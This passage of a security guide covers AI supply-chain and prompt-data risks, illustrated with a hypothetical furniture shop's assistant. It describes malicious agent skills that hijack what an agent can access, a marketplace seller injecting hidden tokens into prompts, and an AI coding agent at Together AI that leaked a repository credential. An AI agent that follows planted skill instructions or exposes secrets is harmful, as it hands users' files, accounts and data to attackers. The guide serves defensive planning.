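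Attackers soon began uploading malicious skills. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported at least 14 uploaded between 27 and 29 January. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) put the number at more than 230 by 1 February, including some on GitHub. The security company Koi then counted 341, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, according to Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026).

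The rise from 14 to 341 in about a week partly reflects how hard people were looking. One campaign accounted for 98% of Koi's total, so the total is better evidence of one busy group than of hundreds of separate attackers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. That rate is very high compared with the handful of poisoned templates on Hugging Face, but it applies only to the skills Bitdefender looked at in a very young registry.

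Most of the skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. The attackers mainly fooled human readers, using the skills' documentation to persuade them to run commands that installed malware. The malware stole cryptocurrency keys, saved browser passwords and server login credentials.

Unit 42 is more worried about skills that work on the agent directly. Once installed, a skill can use whatever the agent can use, including files, the command line and accounts where the user is already logged in. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, because the agent is built to follow instructions.

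OpenClaw has since added a way to report suspicious skills, but this helps only after someone has found one. If the furniture shop wanted a skill that tracks deliveries, a member of staff should read all of it, including any script it downloads, and be suspicious of any skill whose instructions involve pasting in a command. The shop should then pin the approved copy, as it does its model, and run the agent under an account that can read only delivery dates. The task is small enough that the staff could also write the skill themselves in an afternoon.

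## Stolen and exposed prompts and logs

An intruder at an inference provider can read many companies' prompts and everything their customers type, which is far more than the short text of one stolen system prompt. On 19 November 2026 the security company Dragos revealed that attackers had stolen such data from three providers. The earliest theft was in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos planted traceable secrets in about two million prompts and waited for somebody to use them.

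Three days later OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many inference providers, dropped three providers. It also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, through which providers offer particular models. Under ZDR, a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

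According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution rather than for proven violations, and the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* notes that neither company has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three.

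### Who can read a request on its way to a model

The furniture shop's gateway sends hard questions directly to one provider. If the shop used a router such as OpenRouter to get lower prices, each question could pass through several more companies. Encryption protects the question as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it to forward or answer it. Each can therefore read the customer's message, the shop's system prompt and the model's answer.

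| Who handles the request | Why | What Dragos found |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Chooses a provider and forwards the request | One secretly sent some requests to a marketplace |
| Marketplace seller | Offers the model at the lowest price | Some collected customers' prompts |
| Hosting provider | Runs the model | Attackers stole data from three |
| Laboratory that made the model | May receive requests from hosts that resell its models | One opened links found in customers' prompts |

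The marketplace sellers could steal prompts by switching on logging, so they didn't need to break in. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that they looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand.

Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The shop's server checks the hash of its system prompt before sending a request, so it could not detect text added later.

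Dragos mapped these routes in two ways. It included in each request a link to an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error message from the next system in its own, so the message that comes back exposes the chain. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify, so the shop would have little chance of vetting that supplier.

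### How planted keys exposed the thefts

The planted secrets included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that recorded every action. Dragos put each key in only one request, so if anyone used a key, Dragos would know which prompt they had read, along with its route and privacy setting.

In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived.

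The attacker tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and more credentials, and tried to create new users to keep access. On 1 November, the attacker also used ARTEX, the AI agent behind the malicious Hugging Face models later that month, to confirm that the keys still worked. One rented server used secrets from two of the providers almost immediately, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

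The attacker also tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models. Criminals often resell this kind of access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites incidents in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day.

The method is convincing because the keys existed nowhere else, but it detects only people who use them. A thief who wanted customers' addresses could copy those without trying the keys. Three is therefore a minimum, and the experiment can't show what share of providers have intruders.

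### What a promise not to retain data covers

McDaniel (2026) writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the request. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that removes secrets before they reach a model, but the findings support the point. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting. In the largest, the attacker apparently copied requests before any retention setting could take effect. "A privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

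A provider can also break its promise not to retain or collect data. One Chinese laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, so the settings evidently gave no protection there. One large US provider was also still visiting a link from a single request more than two months later.

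On 24 November the Chinese laboratory MiniMax offered an explanation for similar behaviour. The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax switched this off for the routes it had identified and deleted the saved addresses. Apart from the visits, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

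The explanation may bear on a strange finding by Dragos. Twenty-four days after one test prompt, somebody posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, a security log of web addresses would have been enough to find the full link, and staff might have been looking into Dragos's report. Either way, somebody had kept at least part of the request for over three weeks.

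Web addresses alone can be sensitive. If the furniture shop emails customers a link that opens their order without a login, anyone who finds the link in a log can open the order too.

Prompts can leak even when no log is exposed. Many providers briefly cache the processed opening of a prompt so they can answer the next request with the same opening faster. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess and measure the delay to learn whether somebody else recently sent the same text. Most providers now separate caches by account, but if a router sends all its customers' requests through one account, those customers could still share a cache.

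Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing, doesn't remove the risk either. On 8 November an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that ran models on a server at NEAR AI, which offers confidential computing. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

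ZDR still helps protect past conversations from a thief who breaks in later. Suppose the shop sends its provider 1,000 conversations a day. A thief who copies the provider's stored records once gets 730,000 conversations if the provider keeps them for two years, 30,000 if it keeps them for 30 days, and almost none if it honors its ZDR promise. But a thief who spends four months copying requests as they arrive gets about 120,000 conversations under any of these policies.

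### Copies kept for testing

A provider can protect its main systems well and still lose prompts that its engineers have copied elsewhere. In June and July 2026, Together AI collected samples of customers' requests to three models for testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub. An outsider downloaded the samples and tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Five of the exposed secrets were decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

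Fireworks AI, a provider with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, a criminal group stole account and billing information and credentials. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider. They got billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

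Customers of Notion, an app for notes and shared documents, were among those affected. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how its customers used AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the second breach exposed some Notion AI chats. A person who typed a question into Notion was therefore relying on Notion, Fireworks and Fireworks' cloud provider, but may have heard only of Notion.

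The warning came back through the same chain, and Notion heard of an incident on 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines. Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted all the data it had there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

Deleting the data prevented it from being stolen again but could not undo the original theft, and may have made it harder to establish whose data was involved. If the furniture shop is ever in this position, it should first ask its provider for a list of the data the provider holds. The shop's contract should require the provider to name its own suppliers, report a suspected breach within a fixed number of days, and apply the same rules to test copies as to production data.

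### DeepSeek's open database

The shop could avoid outside providers by running every model itself, but it would still have to protect its own logs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that runs its own chatbot, left a database of logs open to the internet in January 2025.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the exposed database during a routine look at DeepSeek's public websites. They listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and checked which services each one offered. Two led to the database, which required no password. It held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' messages in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

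Anyone who found the database could also have controlled it, so the mistake threatened the integrity and availability of the logs as well as their confidentiality. DeepSeek closed the database in less than an hour, according to Wiz's chief technology officer, who thought it was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

Wiz needed no stolen key or software flaw. The furniture shop can run the same check on itself by listing its internet addresses every week and trying to connect to each from outside without logging in. Its log database should accept connections only from the few internal machines that use it, so that forgetting to require a password would not expose it to everyone.

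### Why companies keep logs

Deleting all records immediately would prevent many of these losses, but companies have good reasons to keep some. One reason is to detect abuse that is visible only across many accounts, such as the distillation campaigns against Anthropic.

Developers also need examples of failures. If the shop's assistant quotes the wrong delivery date, the engineer needs the conversation to find out why. Auditors and investigators need to know who did what. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the July intrusion partly from its own logs. Finally, the shop trains its model on rated conversations.

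These purposes need different records. An investigator looking for a stolen staff account needs login times and file names, not the text of a customer's complaint. Keeping a single log for all of them is a problem because the company then has to store the most detailed records any purpose needs, for the longest time any purpose needs.

### The court orders on ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can force a company to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the chatbot used their work. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, and the publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete theirs.

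On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected most consumer accounts and many business customers. OpenAI said that business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected because it didn't store their data.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. One user who asked to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang replied that a private company keeping data for a lawsuit was not surveillance, and a higher judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

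A second dispute was about what OpenAI had to hand over. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

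Stein upheld this order too, on 5 January 2026. The court accepted that users had a privacy interest but considered the safeguards sufficient. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see what remained. Stein also distinguished ChatGPT's users, who had chosen to send OpenAI their messages, from people whose telephones the government had tapped. Conversations that didn't reproduce an article could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence.

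The argument about relevance is persuasive, since a selection of suspicious conversations can't show how people typically use ChatGPT. But the privacy safeguards are weaker than they sound. Even after software removes names and telephone numbers, a message about an unusual illness, a small town and a particular employer may still identify its writer. The protective order binds the lawyers and experts in the case, but not a thief who breaks into their computers.

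The furniture shop should plan for a smaller preservation order of this kind. If a customer sues over a refund, the shop should be able to preserve that customer's conversations without suspending deletion for everyone else. It should store the preserved conversations separately and record who can end the hold.

### Limiting what a thief can find

The most reliable protection is not to collect the information. The shop's assistant can ask for an order number and let ordinary code look up the address, so the address never enters the prompt. Before sending or storing a message, the gateway can replace card numbers, passwords and keys with placeholders. Software can recognise many keys by their format but will miss some, so the shop should also search its stored logs for credentials, as Red Canary's *ai infrastructure* recommends. NEAR AI found two customers' keys in its logs after its breach.

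These filters protect only traffic that passes through the gateway. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) describes a study of 22.4 million prompts from 2025, in which 17% of sensitive data exposures involved personal or free accounts. The shop should give its staff an approved tool, or they may paste customers' complaints into their own accounts.

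If the shop uses a router, it should select the ZDR setting for every request and test whether the setting changes the route. Switching off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes only providers that train on customers' data, and the remaining providers may still store it. The shop can avoid the extra companies by buying directly from the provider that runs the model. It can also send sensitive conversations to its own model, even when the provider's model would answer a little better.

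Encryption protects the records on a stolen disk or backup, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading them through an account that can decrypt them. The shop should therefore limit what each account can do. Support staff could open one customer's conversations at a time, developers could see only copies with personal details removed, and exporting the whole log could require a separate account and a second person's approval.

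Separate retention periods could look like this:

| Record | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | Complaints and debugging | 90 days |
| Conversations chosen for training, with personal details removed | Training and restoring old versions | Until the shop retires the last release that used them |
| Staff logins and changes | Investigating intrusions | One year |
| Time, customer number, provider, and model and prompt versions, without the text | Tracing who was affected | Two years |

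The last row addresses a weakness of early deletion. When Dragos published its findings in November, a shop with a 90-day limit had already deleted its July conversations. With the short record, it could still identify and warn the customers whose messages had gone to a compromised provider. The period for staff activity is one year because a mistake can stay hidden for a long time. At LiteLLM, the master key was exposed more than four months before it was used.

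Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log, since intruders such as LiteLLM's October attacker delete records. Besides sending copies to a separate system, the shop can link the entries with hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with the entry. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing entry 40 makes its stored hash wrong, and correcting that hash makes the hash for entry 41 wrong. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate all the hashes. The shop should therefore save the latest hash somewhere else every hour, so that only entries added since the last save can be changed without detection.

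The shop can delete conversations on schedule without breaking this chain if it puts only a hash of each conversation in the entry and stores the text separately. It should add a random number to the text before hashing and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short message such as "cancel my order" and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

The shop can also copy Dragos's method on a small scale. It could create keys to an empty cloud account, put them in invented customer messages and send those messages to its provider. Using a different key in each place, such as the provider's requests, the shop's own logs and the contractor's copy of the tickets, would show which copy a thief had read.

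How often the shop sends markers matters because a thief may copy requests only briefly. If a thief records everything for two hours, the stolen data will include a marker sent every hour, but has only about a 1% chance of including one sent once a week. Hourly markers would add about 720 short requests a month. If somebody uses a marker, the shop should stop sending requests to that provider, revoke any real credentials that have passed through it, and use its short records to find the customers it needs to warn.
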